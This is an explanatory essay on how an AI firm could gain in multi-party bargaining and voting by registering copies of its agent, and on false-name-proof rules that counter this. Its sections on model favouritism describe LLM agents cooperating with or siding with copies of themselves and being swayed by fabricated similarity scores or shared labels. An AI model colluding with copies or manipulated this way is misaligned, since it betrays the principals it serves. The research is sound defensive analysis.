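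Imai's later paper, *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, shows that this neutrality depends on how the players value money. In one example, one player's payoff is proportional to money, while the payoff of each of the other two is the square root of the money, so four times as much is only twice as good. Without coalitions, these two get a quarter of the money each. If one player represents both of them, they get a third between them. But they can get two thirds by keeping both seats and signing a contract that pays one of them in proportion to the square of their joint winnings. That partner's payoff then rises in proportion to the total, which makes the partner as tough a negotiator as the opponent. A would not need a contract, because it can write the instructions for all of its agents.

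### Who gets to propose

The random-proposer procedure from the majority case confirms that the gain comes from the turns. Suppose a proposal now needs everyone's consent. Let *pᵢ* be party *i*'s recognition probability, *vᵢ* its expected share and *V* the sum of all expected shares. As before, a dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars now, and parties neither reward nor punish earlier offers.

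When party *i* proposes, it must offer every other party *j* at least δ*vⱼ*, the value of waiting. It keeps the remaining 1 − δ(*V* − *vᵢ*). When someone else proposes, party *i* receives δ*vᵢ*. Hence

*vᵢ* = *pᵢ*[1 − δ(*V* − *vᵢ*)] + (1 − *pᵢ*)δ*vᵢ* = *pᵢ*(1 − δ*V*) + δ*vᵢ*

The recognition probabilities add up to 1, so summing this equation over all parties gives *V* = (1 − δ*V*) + δ*V* = 1. Substituting *V* = 1 into the equation gives (1 − δ)*vᵢ* = (1 − δ)*pᵢ*, so each party's expected share *vᵢ* equals its recognition probability *pᵢ* for any δ below 1.

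If the draw is among identities, A proposes with probability *k*/(*k* + 2) and expects that share of the money, as in the Nash solution. If the draw is among principals, A expects a third however many copies it has registered. Under majority rule, the same change would still leave A with most of the money, because its copy would keep a vote. These are A's expected shares with one copy and δ = 0.9:

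| What the copy adds | Majority rule | Unanimity requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal turns only | 35% | 50% |
| A vote only | 73% | 33% |
| Both | 85% | 50% |

A gains little from proposing in a particular round. With one copy and δ = 0.9, it keeps $66,000 when it proposes and receives $54,000 when B or C does. Most of A's gain from the copy comes from its better prospects in later rounds. A would accept $36,000 from another proposer without the copy, but with it A would reject anything below $54,000 because it will make half of the later proposals.

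Britz and colleagues extended the result to a wide range of procedures and to dividing things other than money. In their model, a rejected proposal may end the negotiation. As that risk approaches zero, payoffs approach the weighted Nash solution, where each party's weight is the long-run fraction of rounds in which it would propose. A fixed rotation therefore gives every participant the same weight, so it doesn't protect against copying if each of A's copies has a place in the rotation.

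Their theorem can also be used to test other remedies, such as a rule that no identity may propose twice in a row. A's two identities can still alternate with each other and with B and C, so A makes half of the proposals and keeps its whole gain. Another rule bans any principal from proposing twice in a row and draws the next proposer from the other principals' identities. If A has *k* identities, its long-run fraction of proposals is then *k*/(2*k* + 1), which is 40% with two identities and never more than half. Drawing the proposer from the principals instead of the identities works better than either ban and requires no more information than the ban on principals.

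In some negotiations, parties must work for the chance to propose instead of getting it by lottery or rotation. Yildirim (2006), in *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition*, found that under unanimity two parties with equal marginal costs of effort propose equally often, even if one is more patient. If A's marginal cost is the same however it divides the effort among copies, the copies should bring A no extra turns. Copies would help if each agent's marginal cost rose as it worked more, since A could lower that cost by spreading the work.

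### Would negotiators ignore obvious duplicates?

B and C may know that four of the identities belong to A. In an informal negotiation with no rule about turns or shares, they might naturally treat the four as one party and offer A a third of the money.

Bargaining theory does not settle whether they should. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, started from a consistency condition and a few other general requirements, and derived a whole family of solutions. In each one, a group of *c* members has bargaining power proportional to *c*^α, where α is a constant of at least zero. At α = 0, the number of members makes no difference, and at α = 1 every head counts in full. For values in between, larger groups have more power, but less than in proportion to their size. Applied to A's identities, the formula gives A a share of *k*^α/(*k*^α + 2):

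| A's identities | α = 0 | α = 1/4 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 37% | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 33% | 47% | 61% | 83% |
| 100 | 33% | 61% | 83% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 83% | 98% | 99.98% |

B and C can remove A's incentive to add duplicates only by ignoring them altogether. If they discount duplicates heavily but not completely, A can make up for it with more copies. At α = 1/4, A needs 10,000 identities to get what ten would bring at α = 1. At one cent each, those identities cost about $100 and raise A's payment from $40,000 to $100,000.

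Recognising the duplicates does not remove A's advantage when a formal procedure draws proposers from the list of identities. The calculation above already assumed that B and C know whom the copies serve. B can reject A's offer, but A is likely to make the next one too. B and C could agree to reject anything below $40,000 each, and if both were sure to keep to that, A would do best to give in. But the model excludes such commitments, and A could just as easily instruct its agents to hold out for more.

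Real politicians count heads even inside blocs that everyone recognises. Kamm and Siegenthaler's *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining* cites a 1973 study by Browne and Franklin, which found that parties in a governing coalition receive ministries almost in proportion to the parliamentary seats they bring. Members of a party usually vote together, but their coalition partners do not treat the party as one person. The comparison with A's copies is limited, because parliamentary seats represent voters and help the coalition reach a majority. The copies represent nobody new, so B and C would have a much better argument for refusing to count them.

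That argument is useful only if B and C can tell which identities are duplicates. If A registers its copies under unrelated names, B and C may mistakenly ignore a real participant, who can block the sale under a unanimity requirement.

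## When copies act as one bloc, and what this does to coalitions

The calculations so far assume that A's identities all want money for A and act together to get it. Whether real copies behave this way depends first on how A words their goal.

### Goals that survive copying

An agent's goal is *indexical* if it refers to the agent itself, as in "I should get the money". Copying an agent with this goal creates two rivals, because "I" refers to a different agent in each. A *non-indexical* goal, such as "firm A should get the money", describes an outcome without mentioning who is pursuing it, so an agent with this goal and its copy want the same thing. Bostrom and Shulman write that AIs with non-indexical goals "can simply be copied", which produces a population with identical motives.

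The wording is worth a lot of money to A. With one loyal copy under majority rule, A expects about $101,500 of the $120,000. If all four identities instead wanted money only for themselves, their positions would be identical and each would expect $30,000. A would expect only $60,000 even if it could collect the copy's winnings afterwards. It would no longer have a veto, because B and C could pass a proposal by buying the copy's vote.

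A copy that only wants firm A to have the money gains nothing it cares about from a bribe. Threats also work badly, because the copy loses nothing it cares about if the group expels it and another copy can carry on. Bostrom and Shulman point out that legal systems rely on deterring individuals. When a group's members would sacrifice themselves for a collective goal, they write, sanctions may have to target the goal or the group's creator, which here would mean B and C fining A.

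Copies with the same goal can still vote differently if they believe different things. If the buyer tells only one copy that the offer expires tonight, that copy may accept $50,000 for A while the other holds out for more. A's staff could also split the bloc by accident if they told one copy to close quickly and the other to get the best price.

B could try to split the bloc by feeding one copy a convincing lie, but because the copies are similar, an argument that works on one may win over all of them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind, perfect a manipulation and then use it on the entire "copy clan". If A's agents run on a model that anyone can rent, B can practise on that model first, although B would not know A's private instructions.

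A can avoid most of these problems by letting one agent decide and having a simple script repeat its vote under the other names. So it is reasonable to assume that the bloc will be loyal when voting, as long as A controls the instructions. It is much less certain that instances of one model will act together when they work for different principals.

### Do instances of one model favour each other?

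If A's and B's agents run on the same model, B's agent might favour A's, giving A an ally without any copying. Long and Teplica (2025) looked for such favouritism in *The AI in the Mirror*, using a 20-round game for two players. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A player therefore got back only 0.8 of each point they contributed. Each player earned 16 points in a round if both gave everything, and 10 if both gave nothing.

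GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The experimenters told the models either that they faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they faced themselves. The false claim raised some average contributions and lowered others, by up to about 4 points. Apart from Llama 4, models told to prioritise the common good tended to give less when they thought they faced themselves, while models told to maximise their own payoff gave more. When the experimenters reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, most of the differences shrank to less than a point.

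In a third study, four instances of the same model actually played together. With the cooperative instruction, Sonnet 4 gave as much as 2.5 points more when told this. With the selfish instruction, Sonnet 4 showed no significant change, Qwen3 gave as much as 2.5 points more, and Llama 4 gave less. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. The models do not seem to have generally favored copies of themselves.

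Later experiments found a stronger effect when models were told how similar they were. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, mostly inexpensive ones from 2025 and 2026, on the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten samples for each decision. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

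Six of the nine models always defected at a stated similarity of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a similarity of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but it stopped cooperating at higher scores. This reversal disappeared when the prompt named a test as the supposed source of the score.

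A calculation can justify cooperating with a similar player. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects alone gets 3. If both are cooperating and one considers defecting, it may expect the other to defect too with probability *b*. Its expected payoff from defecting is then *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*, which is less than 2 when *b* is above one half. Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold for their game. The reasoning is controversial because one player's choice does not cause the other's, and GPT-5.4 mini tended to reject it for that reason.

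The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated largely out of self-interest. In every setting they gave great weight to their own payoff and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. The effect was also much weaker with more than two players. One reason to expect trouble in larger groups is that the theory's guarantee weakens as players are added. With *n* players, it guarantees only that the result falls short of the best symmetric one by at most 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹ of a player's range of payoffs. At *b* = 0.9, that limit is 10% of the range for two players but 61% for ten.

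This kind of cooperation is easy to exploit. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could manipulate deployed agents. A might therefore get concessions from B's agent just by claiming that the two think alike.

Names alone can also create factions. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into games where the whole group succeeded or failed together. In one game, at least three quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. In the other, they voted to remove members until only a few remained. Each agent could message two others per round, and no agent gained by favouring its own family.

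The experimenters measured how closely the groups that formed matched the model families, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Without labels, scores in these two games were 0.02 to 0.08, so the agents did not sort themselves by family. With truthful labels, scores were 0.24 to 0.76. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, the factions matched the false labels far more closely than the real models. Agents also formed factions when the labels were arbitrary colours such as teal and coral. On average, labelled groups took 30% more rounds, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

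Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that the system's operator keep a record of model names but hide them from the agents. This would make accidental alliances less likely in a negotiation. But B and C need to know which identities serve A, so a sensible rule would hide each agent's model and disclose its principal.

None of these experiments tested copies that all serve one principal. In the games run by Long and Teplica and by Kundu and colleagues, each instance had its own payoff and therefore a reason to cheat the others. A's copies have no such reason, because every dollar goes to A. The experiments are more relevant to whether B's or C's agents might come to side with A, and on that question the results depend heavily on the model and the prompt.

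### How one identity breaks a coalition

Whether copies are loyal also determines which agreements among the firms can last. A *characteristic function* *v* gives the amount each coalition can secure without help from anyone else. If the three firms have one vote each and decide by majority, any two or all three can secure the full $120,000, while one alone can secure nothing.

A division is in the *core* if it hands out exactly the money available and no coalition can secure more for its members than the division gives them. Under majority rule, each pair of firms (A and B, A and C, B and C) would need at least $120,000 between them. Adding the three pairs counts every firm twice, so the three firms would need at least $180,000 in total. Only $120,000 is available, so the core is empty. For example, if B and C plan to take $60,000 each, A can offer B $70,000 and keep $50,000.

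B and C might protect their plan with a contract that makes it too costly for either to change sides. They hold two of the three votes, so A can't then stop the plan by offering one of them more money. But if A registers a copy before the vote, B and C hold only two of four votes, and their plan no longer has a strict majority.

If the contract lapses at that point, A is a veto player and needs only one of the others. A and B must now get at least $120,000 between them, which leaves nothing for C. If C were getting $5,000, for example, A and B could drop C and share that money. The same argument applied to A and C leaves nothing for B, so the only division in the core gives the whole sum to A.

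B and C can still protect their share if the contract instead binds them to vote together on everything. Each side then has two votes and needs the other's agreement, as in a two-party negotiation. If the next proposer is still drawn from the four identities, each side expects half the money, so B and C get $30,000 each instead of about $9,200. Appointing a joint negotiator cost them money when all three firms had to agree, but here it more than triples their payment.

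B and C's defence is fragile because A can offer B $40,000 to break their contract and still keep $80,000. The contract therefore needs a penalty large enough to deter B from accepting. A's own bloc needs no contract, because neither identity has interests of its own. A second copy would also give A three of the five votes, so B and C could not stop it even if they stayed united.

If A's copy were disloyal, no division would be stable and the core would be empty, as it was before A made the copy. Any three of the four identities could take the whole $120,000, so a stable division would have to give every group of three at least that much. There are four such groups, and each identity belongs to three of them, so the payments would have to total at least $160,000 (4 × $120,000 ÷ 3), which is more than the sum available.

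### Dividing assets among false names

A voting rule gives power even to an identity that owns nothing. B and C could avoid this by paying each participant for what it contributes. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) examines whether agents can still gain by using false names under such a scheme. Its characteristic function assigns values to sets of *skills*, which can be abilities or resources, instead of to sets of agents. Each agent declares its skills to a *mechanism designer*, who knows what every set of skills is worth but not which agent has which skills. Agents can hide skills, spread them over several names or pool them under one name. They cannot claim skills they lack, because the group would find out when it needed those skills.

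A common way to divide the money is the *Shapley value*. An agent's Shapley value is the average value it adds when it joins the group, taken over all possible orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

Suppose a buyer will pay $120,000 for three tables of data, *a*, *b* and *c*, and nothing for an incomplete set. One firm owns *a* and another owns *b* and *c*. Whichever firm arrives last completes the set, and each is last in half of the possible orders, so each gets $60,000. If the owner of *b* and *c* registers them under separate names, there appear to be three owners. Each is last in a third of the orders and gets $40,000, so the firm using two names gets $80,000 in total, or two thirds of the payment instead of half.

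The Shapley value shares this weakness with every scheme that gives equal pay to agents in symmetric positions and hands out all the money. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be *false-name-proof*, meaning that nobody ever gains by using more than one identity. The example is enough to prove it. Such a scheme must give two owners a half each and three owners a third each, so one of two owners can pose as two people and collect two thirds instead of a half.

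An identity with no data adds nothing, so the Shapley value gives it nothing. A needs an asset that it can divide. Yokoo and colleagues assume that each skill is unique and leave duplicated skills to later work, but a copied AI agent duplicates the original's skills. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are three indispensable jobs, each done by a different firm's agent, and the first firm adds a copy that can also do *a*. The four agents can arrive in 24 orders. The original completes the set in two of them and the copy in another two, so together they get a sixth of the money, or $20,000. The original alone would have got $40,000. The firm's pay falls because the redundant copy makes the original replaceable, whereas dividing complementary assets raises a firm's pay. A copy would be worth adding if its extra work raised the value of the whole project.

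One remedy is to apply the Shapley value to skills instead of agents and pay each firm the sum for the skills it declares. Using extra names then doesn't change a firm's pay, but a firm may gain by hiding a skill. Suppose the buyer needs *a* and either *b* or *c*. Skill *a* is worth $80,000 and the other two $20,000 each, so a firm that owns *b* and *c* gets $40,000. If it hides *c*, *b* becomes indispensable and the firm gets $60,000.

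The *anonymity-proof core* is the set of payment schemes that withstand all of these tricks. For each set of declared skills, such a scheme divides the value among the skills in a way that lies in the core, and pays each agent the total for its skills. It must also ensure that nobody gains by declaring fewer skills. When all three tables were necessary, a payment of $40,000 per table met both conditions. The owner of *b* and *c* gets the same $80,000 under one name as under two, so it has no reason to cheat.

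The owner of *b* and *c* does much worse when the two are interchangeable. When both are on offer, the core gives everything to *a*. The owner must not gain by hiding *c*, so *b* must also earn nothing when it is offered without *c*. A firm that owns only *b* is therefore paid nothing, even though *a* cannot be sold without it, because the designer cannot distinguish this firm from one that is hiding *c*.

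The anonymity-proof core can be empty even when every set of skills has a non-empty core. Yokoo and colleagues found an example of this with four skills, but it cannot happen with three skills or in convex games. For such cases, they define a *least anonymity-proof core*, which allows a coalition to receive up to ε less than it could secure alone, with ε as small as possible. It always exists and still makes hiding skills and using false names pointless, but some groups may have a reason to leave.

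Even when schemes exist, there may be many of them, and writing one out can take a lot of space because 30 possible skills give more than a billion sets to cover. *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Ohta, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2006) introduces a shorter way to write schemes and a rule, the anonymity-proof nucleolus, that always selects exactly one. The selected scheme treats symmetric skills equally and lies in the anonymity-proof core whenever that core is not empty.

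Cheating may also be hard to plan, which could offer some protection. Yokoo and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can gain from false names under the Shapley value is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection to three firms with a handful of tables, since A can try every way of dividing its assets.

### Choosing whom to work with

In a *hedonic game*, there is no money to divide, and players care only about who else is in their group. Vallée, Bonnet and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Sybil Manipulations in Hedonic Games*, use the example of an online platform where players sort themselves into separate matches. An attacker whom the others avoid might get into a match under a new name. The study assumes that honest players are indifferent to a single unknown newcomer, and that the attacker can abandon the names it does not need.

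How well false identities work depends on what makes a grouping stable. A grouping is *Nash stable* if nobody wants to move to another group or be alone, whether or not the others would agree. Vallée and colleagues found two basic attacks on such groupings. In the first, the attacker claims to be happy anywhere and has a false identity act on the attacker's real preferences. This can help when the attacker's own wish to move was the only thing making a grouping unstable. In the second, the false identity tries to follow the attacker into every group the attacker dislikes, while the attacker refuses to share a group with it, so no grouping that puts the attacker in a disliked group can be stable.

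If neither attack works, no other attack with one false identity does. In 10,000 random games with six players, the second attack worked in only 67. With more than seven players, fewer than 10% of games were open to any manipulation. Random preferences may not resemble those of real groups, but the attacks need quite special conditions.

The result reverses under *contractual individual stability*, where a member can move only if both the group it leaves and the group it joins accept the move. Suppose A wants to work with B and C, who would rather work without it. A registers a false identity whose stated preference is to join only them. B and C have no objection to the newcomer, and once it is inside, it can block any change to the group because its consent is required like any other member's. Vallée and colleagues prove that one false identity always improves the attacker's chances under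 this rule, unless the attacker was already certain to be satisfied.

### Persuasion by numbers

Copies may also win over a coalition member by appearing to be a majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often 12 language models went along with a majority instead of giving the correct answer. On average, they did so 13.3% of the time when the prompt didn't say who the others were, and 16.7% when it described the majority as members of the model's own group.

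Conformity rose to 16.4% when the model and the majority shared an arbitrary group, and to 17.4% when the shared group was AIs as opposed to humans. It also rose to 16.4% when the majority came from the same model family, with 10 of the 12 models moving in that direction, but that increase was not statistically significant. Claiming kinship would therefore have added only a few points to A's success with these models, which usually resisted the majority anyway. In-group pressure had a larger effect on people in a 1990 experiment that the study cites for comparison, where it raised conformity from 32% to 58%.

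Del Giudice and colleagues saw a related effect when agents discussed difficult science questions and elected a leader, whose answer counted for the group. When agents could see model names, they gave more weight to votes from their own apparent model family, and the groups' success rates were 9% to 11% lower than when names were hidden.

Both experiments tested whether agents are persuaded when many others agree, not how they bargain. The questions had correct answers, and an agent lost no money by agreeing with the others. If ten identities tell B that A deserves $100,000, that gives B no reason to want less for itself. But they could still influence B's view of the facts, for instance by all reporting that the buyer is about to withdraw. B might then accept a worse offer even under a unanimity requirement, where the extra votes have no effect.

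## Voting rules that work without checking identity

B and C may have no way to find out which identities belong to A. They could instead look for a voting rule that makes extra identities useless, so nobody needs to know who is behind them.

A voting rule that works without checking identity would be false-name-proof, so no voter could gain by casting extra votes, whatever the other voters did. The usual definition covers all extra votes, even ones that don't match the voter's real opinion. Researchers often add a second condition, *participation*, meaning that nobody does better by not voting.

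Majority rule is not false-name-proof. In Conitzer and Yokoo's example, one voter with two extra identities can outvote two opponents. The rule otherwise works well for choosing between two options, because nobody gains by voting for the one they like less, and as many voters as possible get the option they prefer.

### Any disagreement leads to a coin flip

Suppose the firms have offers from two buyers, X and Y, and must choose one. The *coin-flip unanimity rule* picks a buyer if every vote favours it, and otherwise flips a fair coin. A single objection therefore gives the other buyer an even chance, whereas under a unanimity requirement it would block the choice.

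Conitzer and Yokoo show that the rule is false-name-proof by going through the situations that a voter who prefers X could face:

- If nobody else votes for Y, one vote for X is enough for X to win.
- If the others have already cast votes for both buyers, the coin decides whatever this voter does.
- If the others have all voted for Y, one vote for X forces a coin flip, and more votes for X don't change the odds.

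However, the rule ignores how many people are on each side. If 100 voters prefer X and one prefers Y, X wins only half the time. Majority rule would satisfy 100 of the 101 voters, while the coin flip satisfies 50.5 on average.

No other false-name-proof rule does better if it also satisfies participation and treats the two options, X and Y, alike. Once both options have votes, an extra vote for X can't change the odds. If it raised X's chance of winning, an existing supporter of X would have a reason to cast it under a false name. If it lowered X's chance, a real supporter would do better not to vote. The same holds for Y, so every contested vote must have the same odds as a vote of one against one, which are even because the rule treats X and Y alike.

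The limits are stricter for rules that involve no chance. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study such rules when voters can cheat only by repeating their own vote, the simplest form of cheating. They prove that if voters may have any preferences, no rule that prevents this cheating and satisfies participation can treat all options alike. A duplicate vote can never change the result under such a rule, so the result depends only on which opinions are present. If some voters want X and others want Y, the rule can decide between them only through a built-in bias toward one.

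The coin-flip rule also doesn't protect against outsiders. An outsider who registers one identity and votes for Y can turn a unanimous choice of X into a coin flip. Registering more identities has no further effect.

### More than two options

Conitzer (2007) proved in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* that, when there are three or more options, every rule satisfying the same conditions works as follows. With some fixed probability, it ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and applies the coin-flip unanimity rule to that pair. The result depends most on the votes when the fixed probability is zero.

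Even so, an option that everybody ranks first can lose, because it may not be in the randomly drawn pair. With *m* options, it wins with probability 2/*m*, which is two thirds for three options and one fifth for ten. If voters disagree about every pair, all options are equally likely to win.

Voters who can't copy themselves may still gain by lying when there are more than two options. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the advantage of a lie by how many copies of the voter's honest vote would be worth as much. Better rules are available for removing the incentive to lie than for removing the incentive to copy. One of these better rules picks two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Another, called *random dictator*, picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite.

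Under random dictator, a voter has no reason to lie, because its ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then that ballot alone decides the result. But the rule is not false-name-proof. It draws among identities, so copies raise a voter's chance of becoming the dictator, just as they raised A's chance of proposing.

### Charging for extra votes

These theorems assume that an extra identity costs nothing. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume instead that everyone's first vote is free and each further vote costs *c*. They measure *c* as a fraction of the value a voter places on getting its preferred option, so *c* = 0.15 means an extra vote costs 15% of that value.

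Their rule for two options still picks a unanimous choice. In a contested vote, the option in the lead wins with probability

min{1, ½ + *c* × (lead in votes)}

At *c* = 0.15, an option leading 3 votes to 2 wins 65% of the time, one leading 5 to 2 wins 95% of the time, and one leading 5 to 1 always wins. Each extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most *c*, so it is never worth more than it costs. The rule is the most responsive one possible, because a tie has to give even odds and someone would buy any further vote that added more than *c*.

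Wagman and Conitzer prove that, for any fixed *c* above zero, the rule's chance of picking the majority's choice approaches 100% as the electorate grows. The rule uses randomness only when the lead is below 1/(2*c*), which is unlikely in a large electorate. If *c* is at least one half, the rule is the same as majority rule.

The result is much less comforting when identities are nearly free. Suppose the choice of buyer is worth $40,000 to each voter. If an extra identity costs $1,000, *c* is 0.025 and a lead of 20 votes is decisive. If it costs one cent, a decisive lead takes two million votes, and an option ahead by 100 votes to 1 wins 50.0025% of the time. With voters split 60 to 40, a lead of two million requires ten million voters. If voters are equally likely to favour either option, a lead that large is typical only with about four trillion voters.

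The group also has to know how much an identity costs. If it designs the rule for identities that cost $1,000 but A can get them for a cent each, A can overturn a vote that it is losing by 2 to 1. Spending 21 cents on another 21 identities would raise its chance of winning from 47.5% to 100%. The safe value of *c* is the lowest one that applies to any voter, so a single party that can get agents cheaply and has a lot at stake lowers it for everyone.

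Voters who share the cost of extra votes can defeat the rule even if *c* is high. In a 2 to 2 tie at *c* = 0.15, if one supporter of X casts an extra vote and the other pays half the cost, each gains 0.15 and pays 0.075. To prevent this, each extra vote must raise an option's chance of winning by no more than *c* divided by the number of supporters who could share its cost. An option leading by 5 to 2 then wins 66% of the time instead of 95%.

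The resulting rule does not approach majority rule as the electorate grows. At *c* = 0.1, an option supported by two thirds of the voters has about a 57% chance of winning, however many voters there are. Sharing costs requires trust or a contract, which may deter people in an anonymous online poll. Parties already negotiating over money could share costs easily.

### Estimating how many identities people hold

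A group could also tolerate some cheating and ask how often it changes the result. Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012), in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, study votes between two options in which each voter's number of identities is drawn independently at random. The organisers can influence how many identities a voter is likely to have, for example by requiring a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The paper gives a criterion for comparing such measures and a statistical test of whether the announced winner is likely to be the right one.

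Suppose, in this model, that 60 voters prefer X and 40 prefer Y. If each voter is equally likely to have one identity or three, the extra votes mostly cancel out and Y almost never wins. But if 99% of voters have one identity and 1% have 1,000, Y wins about one election in five, because one voter with 1,000 identities can outvote all the voters who have one. A limit on identities can therefore protect the result if it stops large-scale cheating, even if many voters still cheat on a small scale.

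This approach assumes that the number of identities each person draws is unrelated to the vote. If identities cost almost nothing, A will count the votes on the other side and register as many identities as it needs to win. Knowing how many identities people usually hold then doesn't help, and past elections are a poor guide to one in which A has more at stake.

If the voters are AI agents, a CAPTCHA that worked would exclude the honest ones too. Another option is to limit registrations from one internet address, but Conitzer and Yokoo note that the limit must be fairly high because many people can share an address. They also warn that such measures may stop someone from getting a huge number of identities but still allow a few, which can be enough to make cheating worthwhile. In the three-firm negotiation under majority rule, A got most of its gain from one copy.

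### Favouring the status quo

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, assume that false identities cast a known fraction σ of all votes. They protect the status quo by requiring a proposal to win more than ½ + σ/2 of the votes, which equals half of the genuine votes plus all of the false ones. Even if every false identity supports a proposal, it can pass only if more than half of the genuine voters also support it. They call this property *safety*, and no lower threshold guarantees it.

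Keeping the status quo forever would also be safe, so a second property, *liveness*, requires that the genuine voters can still make a change even if every false identity opposes it. If the genuine voters all agree, they have a fraction 1 − σ of the votes, which exceeds the required ½ + σ/2 only if σ is below one third.

| False share of all votes | Votes needed: more than | Genuine support needed if all false votes oppose: more than |
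|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | Impossible |

The coin-flip theorem covers only rules that treat all options alike, so it does not rule this out. Shahaf and colleagues also require less than false-name-proofness. A voter may still gain from an extra identity, for instance when a proposal is one vote short, but no one can use false identities to impose a change that most genuine voters reject.

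To estimate σ, they suggest drawing a random sample of voters, judging whether each is genuine, perhaps from a Facebook profile, and adding a margin for error. This still requires checking identities, but only for the sample. If new identities are nearly free, the estimate can be out of date before the vote closes. Against 100 genuine voters, an attacker needs 50 false identities to reach one third of the vote and block every change, which would cost 50 cents at one cent each. If the group has set the threshold at 55% because it found 10% of voters to be false, 123 false identities can pass anything by themselves.

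Low turnout also increases the false identities' share of the vote, even if no new ones are created. Shahaf and colleagues assume that everyone votes, but people often don't. An agent can vote every time. If there are 100 genuine voters and ten false identities, the false identities make up about 9% of the total. If only 20 of the genuine voters turn up and all ten false identities vote, they cast a third of the votes.

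The higher threshold can even help A when the vote is about dividing money. If A holds three identities and four other parties hold one each, two of the seven votes are false, so a proposal needs more than 4.5 votes, or five in practice. The two-thirds quota that raised A's expected share from 43% to 80% also required five. The higher threshold protects the status quo, which works well when the danger is an unwanted change but not when everyone loses without a deal.

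### When preferences have a simple structure

Many group decisions are bundles of separate questions. The three firms might be choosing which conditions to attach to the sale, such as an audit, a ban on resale or a time limit. A firm's preferences are *separable* if adding a condition it likes makes the bundle better for that firm, and adding one it dislikes makes it worse, whatever else the bundle contains.

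Fioravanti and Massó (2023), in *False-name-proof and Strategy-proof Voting Rules under Separable Preferences*, looked for rules that involve no chance, allow every possible bundle of conditions, and give voters no reason to lie or repeat their votes. They found that such a rule must adopt each condition either whenever at least one voter wants it or only when every voter wants it. Extra identities don't help a voter in either case, because a single vote is enough to adopt the condition in the first case and to block it in the second.

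The first way lets any voter impose a condition, even if all the others object. The second adopts a condition only if every voter agrees to it. Both treat adopting a condition differently from leaving it out, so the coin-flip theorem, which is about rules that treat the options alike, does not apply to them.

The same pattern appears when the options lie on a line, such as possible lengths for a licence, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The natural choice is the *median*, the middle one of the voters' favourites, but a voter who wants the shortest licence can pull it down by voting several times. Fioravanti and Massó report that Todo and colleagues identified the false-name-proof rules that ignore voters' names and never pick an option when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. With *n* voters, such a rule adds *n* − 1 fixed votes for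 a default option and takes the median of all the votes.

Suppose the default is 12 months. If the firms want 18, 24 and 36 months, adding the two fixed votes for 12 gives 12, 12, 18, 24, 36, and the licence lasts for the median, 18 months. If one firm wants 6 months instead of 18, the result is 12. The group leaves the default only if everyone wants to move in the same direction, and then it moves only as far as the most reluctant voter wants. An extra vote for 36 months doesn't change the result, because the rule also adds another fixed vote for 12.

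Separable preferences are a strong assumption. A firm might want either an audit or a right of inspection but object to having both. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a hiring committee member who would welcome either of two professors but expects chaos if the department hires both. They show that if even one non-separable preference is allowed, no voting rule can at once be false-name-proof, satisfy participation, treat the objects equally, make every bundle a possible outcome, and use only voters' favourite bundles.

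These guarantees hold even when identities are free, since the theorems already assume that extra votes are free. But free identities make it unsafe to assume that the voters are people with a legitimate interest in the decision. If anyone can register, one stranger can impose any condition under the first rule or block it under the second. With thousands of voters, almost every condition will have at least one supporter and one opponent, so the first rule would adopt nearly every condition and the second almost none.

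### Bargaining over money

A rule can be false-name-proof for voting but not for bargaining. Under a unanimity requirement, for example, A gained nothing from a copy's vote but did gain from the copy's turns to propose. The voting theorems take the options as given, while in bargaining much of the power comes from choosing them.

Payments between voters can recover some of the losses caused by the coin flip. Suppose B and C would each earn $30,000 more from buyer X, while A would earn $20,000 more from buyer Y. If A's dissent forces a coin flip, B and C together lose $30,000 on average compared with a certain sale to X, and A gains $10,000. B and C can therefore pay A between $10,000 and $30,000 to vote for X, and all three do better on average than with the coin flip.

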